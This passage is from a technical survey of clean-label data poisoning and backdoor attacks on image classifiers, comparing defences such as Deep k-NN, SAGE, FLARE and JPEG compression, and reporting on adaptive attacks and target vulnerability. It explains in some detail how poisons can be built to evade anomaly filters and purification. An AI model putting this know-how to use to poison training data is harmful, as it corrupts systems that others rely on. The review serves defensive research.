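| Han and colleagues, ε = 16 | 225 | 39 | 95 → 10 | 94.9 → 90.1 |
| Han and colleagues, ε = 22 | 242 | 56 | 100 → 5 | 94.9 → 89.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, ε = 16 | 495 | 31 | 65 → 3 | 92.3 → 86.3 |

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, the Deep k-NN filter barely reduced gradient matching's success. This makes one innocent explanation for the fall in attack success discussed above less likely, namely that gradient matching may depend on only about 40 of its 500 poisons and Deep k-NN might happen to find those.

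The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. The 205 removed images were 0.4% of the training set, and losing so few cannot plausibly lower accuracy by five percentage points. EPIC removed about 20,000 images in the same experiments, and its models were only about two points less accurate than Deep k-NN's. Deep k-NN did not remove unusually valuable images in the gradient-matching tests either. Subtracting the poisons from the total number of images removed leaves 186 to 188 clean images in all nine of Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so the filter probably removed much the same images each time. Losing them had almost no effect on accuracy in transfer learning.

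The Tiny ImageNet results support the same conclusion. SAGE removed 187 of 100,000 images and Deep k-NN removed 220, but accuracy was 61.7% with SAGE and 55.8% with Deep k-NN. Training sets that differ by a few hundred images should not produce models whose accuracy differs by nearly six points.

The most likely explanation is that Han and colleagues did not train all the models in the same way. They state that they used one fixed recipe, including random crops and flips, for their trigger-attack experiments, but they do not say this about the single-image experiments. For gradient matching, they describe training on the filtered data for 200 passes but do not mention crops or flips, or say whether they trained the undefended models the same way.

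Augmenting the training images can weaken gradient matching without removing any poisons. In an experiment by Geiping and colleagues, poisons made without allowing for augmentation succeeded 100% of the time against a victim who did not crop or flip the images, and 32.5% of the time against one who did. When the attacker simulated cropping and flipping while making the poisons, success against the second victim rose to 91.3%.

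Missing augmentation could therefore explain the filtered models' lower accuracy, but on this evidence it would help the attacker. Shorter training would better explain both the lower accuracy and the lower attack success. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that the undefended attack succeeded 45% of the time in full-length training and 25% of the time when training lasted only 40 passes, and a shorter run usually gives a less accurate network. But Han and colleagues report the full 200 passes for their filtered models, so this explanation remains a guess.

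Meta-Sift's results suggest that training may even have differed between defences. At an ε of 22, Meta-Sift found 59 poisons and Deep k-NN found 56, so each left about 440 in the training set. Yet the attack succeeded 60% of the time after Meta-Sift and 5% of the time after Deep k-NN. Either the two filters removed very different poisons or something besides the filtering differed.

Another oddity in Hong and colleagues' figures is that Deep k-NN removed almost the same number of images in two tests, 495 for Witches' Brew and 494 for Bullseye Polytope, although it has no quota and judges each image separately. In the Witches' Brew test, the model trained with Deep k-NN also had almost the same accuracy (86.3%) as the one trained with mild denoising (86.5%), which alters every image. If the defended models shared some other change in training, that change could explain part of both the accuracy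 loss and the protection that Hong and colleagues attribute to denoising. It could not explain everything, because the ℓ2 attacks still succeeded 54% and 66.5% of the time at similar accuracy.

Two controls would settle whether filtering works. One is to train on the unfiltered poisoned data with the same procedure used for the filtered data, and the other is to repeat this after removing the same number of images at random. Neither study reports these controls, so the fall from 75–100% to 10% or less in Han and colleagues' gradient-matching tests is weak evidence that filtering works. SAGE's detection of 480 or more of 500 poisons is much stronger evidence, because that count does not depend on how the victim trains.

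### What survives in transfer learning

**Feature collision and Convex Polytope** rarely survive. Feature collision was weak in Han and colleagues' tests even without a defence, but in Hong and colleagues' tests it succeeded 69% of the time under the per-pixel bound and 99% under the ℓ2 bound. Mild denoising reduced both rates to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, with an ε of 16, denoising reduced feature collision's success rate from 79% to 3% and Convex Polytope's from 95% to about 15%.

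**Bullseye Polytope** is more dangerous. On CIFAR-10, denoising and SAGE stopped it in every trial under the per-pixel bound, and EPIC, DP-SGD and friendly noise stopped at least 85% of attacks. But on Tiny ImageNet, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after mild denoising, so a defender who chose σ from the CIFAR-10 results would have had no protection. Hong and colleagues report that denoising with σ = 0.25 reduced the success rate to between 10% and 15%.

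Some of the Tiny ImageNet figures probably come from few trials. When the victim used a network the attacker did not know, the attack's success rate rose from 9% to 33.3% with mild denoising. Hong and colleagues describe these rates as averages over 100 attacks, but 100 attacks on each of two networks cannot average 33.3%.

The evidence is also limited for small fine-tuning sets. Hong and colleagues tried the 2021 benchmark's setup, with 25 poisons among 2,500 images and an ε of 8. Denoising at σ = 0.5 cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 100% to 10%, but it also cut accuracy from 69% to 56%. They did not test weaker denoising in this setup, so it is unclear whether a defender could have kept more accuracy.

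Deep k-NN is less effective when the target belongs to none of the training classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label photographs of flowers as ships. With 50 neighbours, the filter stopped the attack completely for ordinary CIFAR-10 targets but left its success rate at 66% for the flowers. Stopping the attack on flowers required more than 150 neighbours and the removal of over 70 of the 500 fine-tuning images, 45 of them clean. An attacker who wants a system to accept an unfamiliar object would be using this kind of target.

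The attacker's knowledge still matters more than most defences. When the victim in Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests used a network the attacker did not know, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 8% of the time with no defence. When the victim started from a public network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the rate was 4%, presumably because the attacker had made the poisons for a different network, but accuracy was also lower, at 85%.

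### What survives in from-scratch training

The transfer-learning attacks usually fail here even without a defence. Geiping and colleagues put the Bullseye Polytope and feature-collision objectives into their own attack framework, and the resulting attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against a ResNet-18 at an ε of 16. Against a small six-layer network at an ε of 32, they succeeded 79% and 53% of the time. The main exception at a normal bound is Bullseye Polytope's 30% success rate on Tiny ImageNet, which Han and colleagues' filters did not clearly reduce.

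**Gradient matching** remains the main threat. Friendly noise and mild denoising reduce the usual version's success rate to below 10%, with some loss of accuracy, but the ℓ2 version survives mild denoising. Hong and colleagues did not test the other defences against the ℓ2 version, so their study doesn't show whether friendly noise would have done better.

Starting from the ImageNet-21k network instead of random weights also helps against Witches' Brew, lowering its success from 65% to 14% without any denoising. Adding denoising at σ = 0.25 stopped the attack in all 100 trials and gave 79% accuracy, seven points higher than the same denoising with random starting weights. Hong and colleagues also tried training on the poisoned data for ten passes before switching to denoised data for the remaining 30. This raised accuracy by less than one point at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.1, the attack's success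 stayed at 9%, so the initial training on poisoned data did no measurable harm.

Neither comparison includes **MetaPoison**, so the best evidence on that attack is still the earlier tests, in which the poisoning version of adversarial training left it at 10% and friendly noise left it at 20%.

A stronger form of gradient matching has done better against defences. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use a diffusion model to generate new images of the labelled class, rather than starting from existing photographs. They steer the model slightly towards images whose gradients help the attack, then add the usual perturbation and keep the poisons that best match the attacker's goal. The generated images still fit their labels, and people classified 96.8% of them correctly, compared with 93% of real CIFAR-10 images.

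The attack succeeded 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons (a tenth of the usual budget) and an ε of 16, compared with 20% for ordinary Witches' Brew. Its success rate was still 50% against the spectral signatures filter, 50% against DP-SGD and 40% against mixup. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 91.4%, down from 92.2%.

Souri and colleagues set the defences to preserve accuracy and acknowledge that stronger settings could stop more attacks. The reported rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests that they tested few targets, so the drop from 70% to 50% may not be meaningful. The attacker also needs most or all of the training set to train the diffusion model. Even so, the result shows that 50 poisons can be enough to get past defences at settings a developer might choose.

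Purification might still work against this attack. The attack's success with 50 poisons fell to 10% with an ε of 8, so the generated images depend heavily on the added perturbation, which purification is good at removing. Souri and colleagues did not test JPEG compression, diffusion denoising, friendly noise or EPIC.

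## Which trigger attacks survive the defences

Defenders can look for a trigger that appears in the training images. Sleeper Agent avoids this by keeping its patch out of the training set, and one version of it got past mild denoising. Narcissus, Wicked Oddities and Checkerboard put their triggers into the training images, but filters that stop Narcissus on CIFAR-10 mostly fail against the other two.

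### Five filters on CIFAR-10

Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which add a patch, a blended-in picture or a wave pattern to images that are unusually hard to classify. The attacker poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of one class, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over ten runs.

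| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 / 95 | 13 / 93 | 4 / 90 | 12 / 90 | 10 / 91 | 5 / 54 |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 90 / 95 | 27 / 95 | 89 / 95 | 90 / 94 | 81 / 95 | 7 / 55 |
| Wicked Oddities, blended picture | 94 / 95 | 46 / 95 | 94 / 94 | 56 / 94 | 57 / 94 | 10 / 46 |
| Wicked Oddities, wave | 94 / 95 | 34 / 94 | 94 / 94 | 76 / 94 | 76 / 95 | 7 / 49 |

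Every filter greatly weakened Narcissus, but activation clustering had no effect on Wicked Oddities. SPECTRE and Confusion Training weakened the blended-picture and wave versions of Wicked Oddities but did little or nothing against the patch version. Only SAGE and FLARE substantially weakened all three.

FLARE reduced the attack success rate to about the level of ordinary mistakes. A model with 50% accuracy and evenly spread errors would put 5% to 6% of the images from other classes into any given class, but a model that inaccurate is unusable. SAGE kept accuracy high, but it started with two images already confirmed as poisoned, and the blended-image trigger still worked on about 4,200 of the 9,000 test images (47%).

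Narcissus may have had low success rates partly because the filters removed much of the attacker's class along with the poisons. A network trained on few images of a class rarely predicts it, with or without a trigger. Under Narcissus, accuracy fell by two to five percentage points with the four filters other than FLARE, whereas under Wicked Oddities it hardly changed. Han and colleagues do not report how many images the filters removed in these tests, so this explanation is a guess.

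#### How strong the attacks were to begin with

The undefended success rates in this table are higher than in some other tests. In the original experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, with the same network and budget, the blended-picture attack succeeded 53% to 61% of the time, depending on how the attacker chose the images. Han and colleagues used the published code with its default settings and got 94%. Neither paper explains the gap. The 46% success rate that remained after SAGE is therefore not far below the attack's original rate with no defence.

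Results for Narcissus vary even more. Yang and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with its published settings and 500 poisons, and it succeeded 50% of the time. Bhat and colleagues measured an average success rate of 44% across the ten classes, but 94% for the most vulnerable class. So the 91% in the table is plausible for a vulnerable class but high for an average one.

### Narcissus on CIFAR-100

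Abad and colleagues found Narcissus much less effective in their experiments of November 2025, where it worked on only one of three datasets. Without a defence, it succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it succeeded 84% of the time against a ResNet-18, 82% against a DenseNet-121, 61% against a VGG-19 and 47% against a vision transformer.

Most of the defences that stopped the attack on CIFAR-100 also made the model much less accurate. Meta-Sift and AIBD, a defence based on adversarial examples, had the lowest attack success, but accuracy on clean images fell below 10%. Trap and Replace, which is designed to confine the backdoor to one part of the network and then replace that part, gave the most usable result. It reduced attack success to about 22%, with an accuracy of about 53%, compared with an average of about 80% for undefended models.

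Much of this damage comes from the defences rather than from Narcissus. With no poisons in the training set, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 4% with AIBD, 13% with Meta-Sift and 55% with Trap and Replace. The default settings, which Abad and colleagues used throughout, evidently do not suit CIFAR-100.

They also tested three methods that inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor: Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict each class, and flags a class whose pattern is unusually small. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. The detectors also found AdvDoor, which uses a faint calculated pattern like that of Narcissus but gives its poisoned images wrong labels. So faintness alone does not explain why they missed Narcissus.

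#### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' trigger tests have no defence in common, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Han and colleagues compared filters that remove training images. Most of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested change the training procedure or work on the finished model.

The amount of poison also differs. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, or 1% of the training set, so a clean-label attacker could reach only the lowest two of the four poisoning rates that Abad and colleagues used, 0.5% (half of a class) and 1% (all of it). Han and colleagues poisoned a tenth of a class.

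The share of a class that is poisoned matters for filters that compare images within the class. Activation clustering looks for a smaller group of images, but there is no minority when half of the class is poisoned, and no clean group to compare when all of it is. Meta-Sift also needs most images in each class to be clean. A fairer comparison would poison 50 images of one CIFAR-100 class, to match the share poisoned in the CIFAR-10 tests.

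Averages over several networks also hide differences between them. Abad and colleagues found that Trap and Replace did very well on DenseNet-121, with about 7% attack success and 63% accuracy across all the attacks, but left attack success at about 51% on the vision transformer. A developer would therefore need results for their own type of network.

### Checkerboard with 20 poisons

Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard against 19 defences, with 20 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and an ε of 10. Without any defence, Checkerboard succeeded 96% of the time and Narcissus less than 1% under the same limits. They repeated most of the tests on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 520 poisons and an ε of 16, where Checkerboard succeeded 84% of the time without a defence.

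Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of poisons the filter found, followed by the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged. ASSET trains a network to give poisons a higher loss than clean images, using 1,000 images known to be clean. PoisonSpot, designed for clean-label attacks, tracks how each image affects the network's weights during training.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
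|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0 / 15 | 0 / 19 |
| Confusion Training | 0 / 1.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 |
| ASSET | 25 / 39 | 11 / 26 |
| PoisonSpot | 5 / 74 | Not tested |
| FLARE | 0 / not reported | 0 / not reported |

Every filter for which both rates were reported flagged a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean images. PoisonSpot flagged 74% of the images but caught only one of the 20 poisons on average, whereas flagging the same share at random would have caught about 15. It also needed over 100 gigabytes of memory on CIFAR-10, so Yang and colleagues could not run it on the larger images.

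The small number of poisons helps explain why spectral signatures failed. Twenty poisons are 0.4% of a class of 5,000 images. At that share, the proof by Tran and colleagues guarantees success only if the average features of poisons and clean images lie about 39 standard deviations apart.

Methods that change training or repair the finished network did no better. The five that Yang and colleagues tested left Checkerboard's success rate at 95% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and 83% to 84% on the ImageNet subset. ABL, which looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast, failed because the poisoned images' losses were at least as high as those of clean images. ABL also reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points.

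Seven more methods look for signs of a backdoor in a model or class, and none detected Checkerboard reliably. Neural Cleanse gave the poisoned CIFAR-10 model a score of 0.96, below its alarm threshold of 2. It looks for small, concentrated triggers, but Checkerboard changes every pixel slightly. FREAK, which checks test images for high-frequency triggers, did somewhat better, catching 49% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagging 14% of clean ones.

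#### Simple filtering works better

Ordinary JPEG compression stopped the attack that had evaded all these methods. The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| JPEG quality | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 / 94.6 | 83.8 / 69.9 |
| 95 | 44.8 / 93.9 | 53.7 / 69.3 |
| 85 | 0.6 / 92.4 | 0.2 / 69.5 |
| 75 | 0.8 / 91.5 | 0.2 / 69.4 |
| 50 | 0.9 / 89.7 | 0.1 / 68.0 |

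At quality 85, compression lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on the ImageNet subset. Doubling the trigger's strength in the CIFAR-10 test images did not make the attack work again at quality 85 or below.

Yang and colleagues used a more precise filter. They converted each image into a sum of wave patterns, removed the finest ones and rebuilt the image. This removes nearly all of the checkerboard's signal. On CIFAR-10, removing a 4 by 4 block of the 32 by 32 coefficients reduced the attack's success rate to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy.

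Yang and colleagues describe these filters as preprocessing. They probably trained the networks on filtered images too, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 88% after they replaced each pixel with the average of a 5-by-5 area. A network trained only on sharp images would be unlikely to do so well on images this blurred.

A filter built specifically for Checkerboard did worse than JPEG. It measures how much of the checkerboard pattern an image contains and subtracts that amount. The attack still succeeded 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53% on the ImageNet subset. This is surprising, because exact subtraction should make a triggered image identical to its filtered clean version:

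$$(x+\alpha q)-(c+\alpha)\,q=x-c\,q$$

Here $q$ is the checkerboard pattern, $\alpha$ its strength and $c$ the small amount of the pattern already in the clean image $x$. The equation fails where colour values reach the end of the scale. In a white area, for example, the trigger can darken pixels but not lighten them, so subtracting a uniform pattern leaves a trace. This clipping may explain why the attack survived, but Yang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

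The attacker can also make the pattern coarser. With squares of 2 by 2 pixels and 100 poisons on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 24% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 95% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength at test time. How well JPEG compression works as a defence therefore depends on how fine the pattern is, and a defender cannot assume that an attacker will choose the finest one.

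### How the design of the trigger matters

A filter's results depend heavily on the attack, as the tests in *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) show. On CIFAR-10, FLARE found every image poisoned by the label-consistent backdoor, an older attack with a visible patch, and flagged no clean images. Activation clustering and Confusion Training found none of the poisons. FLARE also stopped Narcissus and Wicked Oddities but cut accuracy to about half, and it found none of the Checkerboard poisons.

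The poisoning rate may explain much of this. Hou and colleagues set it at 10% of the training set. If that rate also applied to the label-consistent backdoor, the attacker poisoned the entire target class, which would explain why activation clustering found no separate group within it. The rate was 1% for Narcissus and Wicked Oddities and 0.04% for Checkerboard. FLARE can separate thousands of poisoned images that form a compact group, but a few scattered ones may not form a group for it to find.

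Narcissus and Checkerboard rely on faint patterns that a network learns easily. Such a pattern can be hard to find by comparing features, especially when the attacker needs only 20 poisons. But if the pattern consists of fine detail, the defender can destroy it without finding the poisons. JPEG compression did this to both attacks on CIFAR-10.

Wicked Oddities instead puts more visible triggers on images that were already unusual for their class. These poisons may differ too much from one another to form a clear group, which might also explain why two known poisons helped SAGE less than they did against single-image attacks.

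The original tests of Wicked Oddities used defences that work on a trained model or its inputs. STRIP disturbs a test image and measures how uncertain the predictions become, on the assumption that a trigger keeps them steady. Nguyen and colleagues found similar uncertainty for triggered and clean images, so the attack survived. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. The attack also survived this defence, and throughout the pruning it remained more successful than the same attack on randomly chosen images. Both tests used only the wave trigger on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

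Neither these tests nor the comparison by Han and colleagues included a method that purifies every training image, so they don't show whether purification would stop Wicked Oddities. The results for coarser checkerboards suggest that JPEG compression would be less effective against the wave and the blended picture, because both contain broad patterns that it tends to preserve. The blended picture also changes colour values far more than the perturbations in most purification tests do.

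The patch may be easier to stop with CutMix, which worked well against a small patch at the same budget in tests by Borgnia and colleagues. But without a defence, the attack in those tests was only half as successful, so CutMix would need to be tested against a patch on deliberately chosen images before a defender could rely on it.

Other recent attacks also evade filters that look for outliers. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) presents triggers that can produce any label the attacker chooses. In its clean-label tests, poisons had spectral scores similar to those of clean images, and STRIP could not separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Neural Cleanse is also poorly suited to this attack because it assumes a patch-shaped trigger and a single attacked class.

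An attacker can combine a well-designed trigger with well-chosen images. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-Only Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) does this with components that can be added to many existing attacks. One component varies the trigger's strength between the red, green and blue channels according to how sensitive human vision is to each, so the trigger can be stronger without becoming easier to see. A defence tested only on faint triggers or only on well-chosen images might not stop such a combination.

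## How results change when the attacker adapts or the target is easy

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker did not plan for the defence. When the attacker does, the defence can fail, as JPEG compression did against the checkerboard trigger once its squares were larger. Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if its designer took the defence into account.

### How attacks get past filters

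Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to evade five common filters. The filters removed unusual examples, such as those far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, or badly fitted by a model. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters, but the new ones did. With only 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

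A filter gives every example an anomaly score $s$ and removes those above a cutoff. An attacker who knows the score can make staying below the cutoff a condition of the attack:

$$\max_{\text{poisons}}\;L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,y)<\tau_y\;\text{ for every poison }(x,y)$$

$L_{\text{test}}$ is the error on test data, $\hat\theta$ is the weights the defender ends up with after filtering, and $\tau_y$ is the cutoff for class $y$. This attack works well against filters based on class averages, because a few poisons hardly move the averages. The attacker needs a different method against filters based on nearest neighbours, so Koh and colleagues placed the poisons close together, which gave each one near neighbours and made it look normal. Deep k-NN, the filter of Peri and colleagues, has a related weakness if its neighbourhoods are too small.

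The experiments differ from clean-label poisoning in important ways. They used linear classifiers and text data, and the attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the test data, and did not have to make the poisons look normal to a person. An attacker who can change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps has much less freedom. With a deep network, the attacker must also predict the features that the filter will use.

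But image filters have the same basic problem. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* points out that an attacker can make poisons that minimise any measure of anomaly. A filter that stops every older attack may therefore have succeeded only because those attacks weren't designed to evade it. A certificate avoids this problem by covering every attack within its limits, but the limits of existing certificates are too small to cover the usual attacks.

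### Which defences faced an adaptive attack

About 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues audited considered an adaptive attacker, but the quality of the tests varies a lot. The table lists tests that developers ran on their own defences.

| Defence | How the attacker adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against poisons | Trained the surrogate with the same defence where possible | Success of 0% for gradient matching, 10% for MetaPoison, 10% for Bullseye Polytope (final layer only) and 25% for the hidden-trigger attack |
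| Mixup of four images | Used the same mixup on the surrogate | Gradient matching rose from 5% to 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | Used the same augmentation on the surrogate | Gradient matching rose from 5% to 20% |
| Friendly noise | Averaged over noise patterns while making the poisons | Sleeper Agent rose from 22% to 31%, within the margin of error |
| Meta-Sift | Gave the poisons a low loss or a high weight | Meta-Sift still selected no poisons, but Narcissus itself almost stopped working |
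| ECLIPSE | Made the poisons on a classifier built from the diffusion model | Accuracy stayed at 83% |

Mixup is the clearest example of a defence that fails when the attacker adapts, because the attacker got past it with an existing method by training the surrogate model in the same way as the victim.

Adversarial training against poisons has the best evidence of withstanding an adaptive attacker. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* explains that almost any change to training can defeat an attacker who doesn't expect it, because the surrogate no longer resembles the victim's network, so the adaptive attacker retrained the surrogate with the same defence and settings. Another version of the attack also ran the defence's own poison-making step while optimising the poisons, but this made the optimisation too difficult and weakened the attack. Even so, a failed adaptive attack may just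 be badly designed, as in the Meta-Sift and ECLIPSE tests.

EPIC drops images with isolated gradients, so an attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients stay close together throughout training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* argues that making such poisons would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. It adds that starting from similar base images does not produce such clusters, but leaves open whether optimising the choice of base images would. However, the amount of computation required is weak protection. Koh and colleagues also faced an optimisation problem that took too much computation to solve exactly, and found three approximations that were good enough.

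DP-SGD is also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* notes that, while making the poisons, the attacker can alter gradients in the same way as the defence.

Hong and colleagues call for research on the strongest attacker who could still succeed after their diffusion defence has denoised the data. They do not conclude from the defence's success that clean-label poisoning is harmless.

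#### SAGE

Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on SAGE but did not test any. SAGE removes images that resemble known poisons more than they resemble known clean images, so an attacker could try to make new poisons less like the known ones or more like the clean images. The researchers see two obstacles for the attacker, who may not have the feature extractor's weights and does not know which images the defender will verify.

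The first obstacle may not be hard to overcome. Training the extractor took about 30 minutes on a public dataset, so an attacker could train a similar one and hope that the poisons transfer, as most attackers already do with surrogate models. The second obstacle is more serious, because the defender chooses the verified images after the attack. Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows those images in advance.

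They consider a third strategy more fundamental. The attacker could make the poisons differ from one another, so that knowing two of them would help little in finding the rest. The attacker would not need to know the extractor or the verified images, but each poison might become less effective. Evading EPIC requires roughly the opposite, because the poisons need to stay close together. A defender who used both filters might therefore be harder to evade, although one filter measures closeness in features and the other in gradients. Nobody appears to have tested the combination, and in the 2018 experiments a single attack could evade several filters at once.

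### Easy and hard targets

The choice of target image can matter as much as the choice of defence. In work first posted in September 2025 and since revised, Xu and colleagues tried to predict which test images an attacker can poison, without running any attacks. Their simplest measure is how often networks trained on clean data classify the image correctly during training:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big]$$

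EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. $f_{m,n}$ is the network from training run $m$ after $n$ passes over the data, and the term in brackets is 1 if that network gives the target its true label $y_t$. The CIFAR-10 estimate uses 100 runs of 40 passes each, or 4,000 predictions per image. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing lies near a class boundary, where a few poisoned training images can push it across.

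They then ran 72,000 gradient-matching attacks on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, using every wrong label and eight sets of starting weights. The table gives the percentage success rates from these and smaller tests, with a budget of 1% unless stated otherwise.

| Test | High EPA (predicted hard) | Low EPA (predicted easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, airplanes | 47 | 94 |
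| Gradient matching, dogs, 0.1% budget | 26 | 66 |
| Feature collision, final layer only | 1 | 28 |
| Bullseye Polytope, final layer only | 50 | 95 |
| Gradient matching on Tiny ImageNet, 0.05% budget, two attacker's labels | 66 and 78 | 25 and 53 |

Some "easy" targets are images that a clean network already gets wrong. One photograph of a car had an EPA of under 3%, so an attack would need to do little to make a network misclassify it. But ordinary mistakes do not explain the whole difference. In the final-layer tests, Xu and colleagues used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, and the difference was still large.

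In a test with ten easy and ten hard targets, raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on hard targets only from 64% to 73%. On easy targets, a budget of 0.1% (50 images) was enough for 70%, about the same as 5% (2,500 images) achieved on hard ones.

EPA is much better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary images. For 200 random images from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation for Bullseye Polytope was stronger, at −0.51. On Tiny ImageNet, the relationship was reversed. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few for stable predictions during training. They also used only eight runs on that dataset, rather than 100.

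A network's confidence at the end of training is not enough to identify easy targets. In one test, two groups of airplane images both had average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other. The groups could be told apart only by the network's behaviour on them earlier in training.

#### Measures for a particular wrong label

EPA does not depend on the label the attacker wants, although this also affects success. A second measure, the *poisoning distance*, does. It is the size of the smallest single step that makes a clean network give the target $x_t$ the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$:

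$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\;f(x_t;\,\theta-\eta g)=y_{\text{adv}}\big\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the clean network's weights and $g$ is the gradient of the mislabelled target. A larger $\delta$ should mean a harder attack. Computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels takes just over a second and requires only the trained network.

The third measure estimates the smallest poison budget. At the altered weights $\theta_p=\theta-\delta g$, the clean images pull the network back towards its old predictions, and the poisons have to cancel that pull. The estimate is

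$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\,g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{K},\,0\right\}$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient of the clean training images at those weights and $K$ depends only on the number of classes. This is a lower limit for reaching one particular set of weights. Other weights may also misclassify the target, so τ does not guarantee that a smaller attack will fail.

For ships, the hardest label for the attacker had an average δ of 0.119 and a success rate of 67%, while the easiest had an average δ of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%. Each measure ordered the easiest and hardest labels correctly for eight of the ten classes. The paper identifies the exceptions as dogs and cats, where the success rates are close together. Both measures failed more clearly on horses, where they got the order wrong even though the success rates differed by 18 percentage points.

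#### Which targets to test

An average over random targets hides these differences. If a defence lets through 10% of attacks, every target might have a one-in-ten chance of being misclassified, or attacks on a tenth of the targets might always succeed. The second case is much worse for a defender, since an attacker may be able to find those targets. An attacker who needs one specific photograph misclassified learns little from a high average success rate.

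Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets. They argue that an attack that works only on images near a class boundary is not a serious threat to other images. An attacker who wants to get a particular bag past a scanner cannot swap it for an easier one, so success on hard targets is a better test of what the attack can do.

A defence should be tested on the easiest targets, because an attacker with several suitable targets would choose the one most likely to be misclassified. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect the most vulnerable images first, for example by inspecting them or comparing the predictions of several models. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same measures to find easy targets, but consider the added risk small.

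In practice, a defender may be unable to rank the targets. EPA requires networks trained on clean data, and a defender with enough clean data would not need the poisoned set. The defender also needs the target image, which in the luggage example does not exist until the attacker's bag arrives. The measures are therefore most useful to researchers, who could report success on easy and hard targets separately when testing a defence.

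### Better base images

Most tests also start from random base images, which makes attacks look weaker than they could be. Careful image selection makes Wicked Oddities and Sleeper Agent much stronger. The guided-diffusion attack of Souri and colleagues instead generates base images suited to poisoning, then perturbs them as usual.

Generated poisons have the greatest advantage when the attacker controls few images. In CIFAR-10, 25 generated poisons succeeded 30% of the time, while Witches' Brew, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded with the same number. On ImageNet, with an ε of 16, 100 generated poisons (0.008% of the training set) succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 20% for Witches' Brew. With an ε of 8, 50 generated poisons succeeded 40% of the time, while 50 ordinary ones never did.

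Generated base images also help other attacks. With 200 poisons and a large ε of 32, they raised Bullseye Polytope's success rate against a small network from 20% to 60%. With 50 poisons, they raised the hidden-trigger attack's success rate from 1.5% to 17.6%. When Souri and colleagues combined the images with Sleeper Agent's method, 50 poisons made the trigger work 48% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary Sleeper Agent.

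Spectral signatures lowered that trigger attack's success rate to 16%, mixup to 24% and DP-SGD to 28%, all with accuracy above 90%. Neural Cleanse had no effect. Better base images therefore make a small poisoning budget much more dangerous, but they do not necessarily get an attack past a filter.

Some of the improvement may come from keeping only the best poisons. Souri and colleagues do not separate this step from generating the images in their main comparisons. Either way, a test with random base images underestimates what an attacker with 50 images can do.

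### An attack must be hard to detect and hard to repair

Other evidence suggests that standard tests make attacks look too strong. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, point out that researchers usually test either detection or removal, but a trigger attack has to survive both. Detection may lead people to inspect the model more closely or discard it. If the defender can repair the model with little effort, they can do so as a precaution without detecting anything.

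Their repair method fine-tunes a trained model on a small set of trusted images, changing its features for these images as much as possible while keeping its predictions correct and its weights close to the originals. The trusted images contain no trigger, so nothing in this training preserves the trigger's link to the attacker's class. Their detector then searches for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired one.

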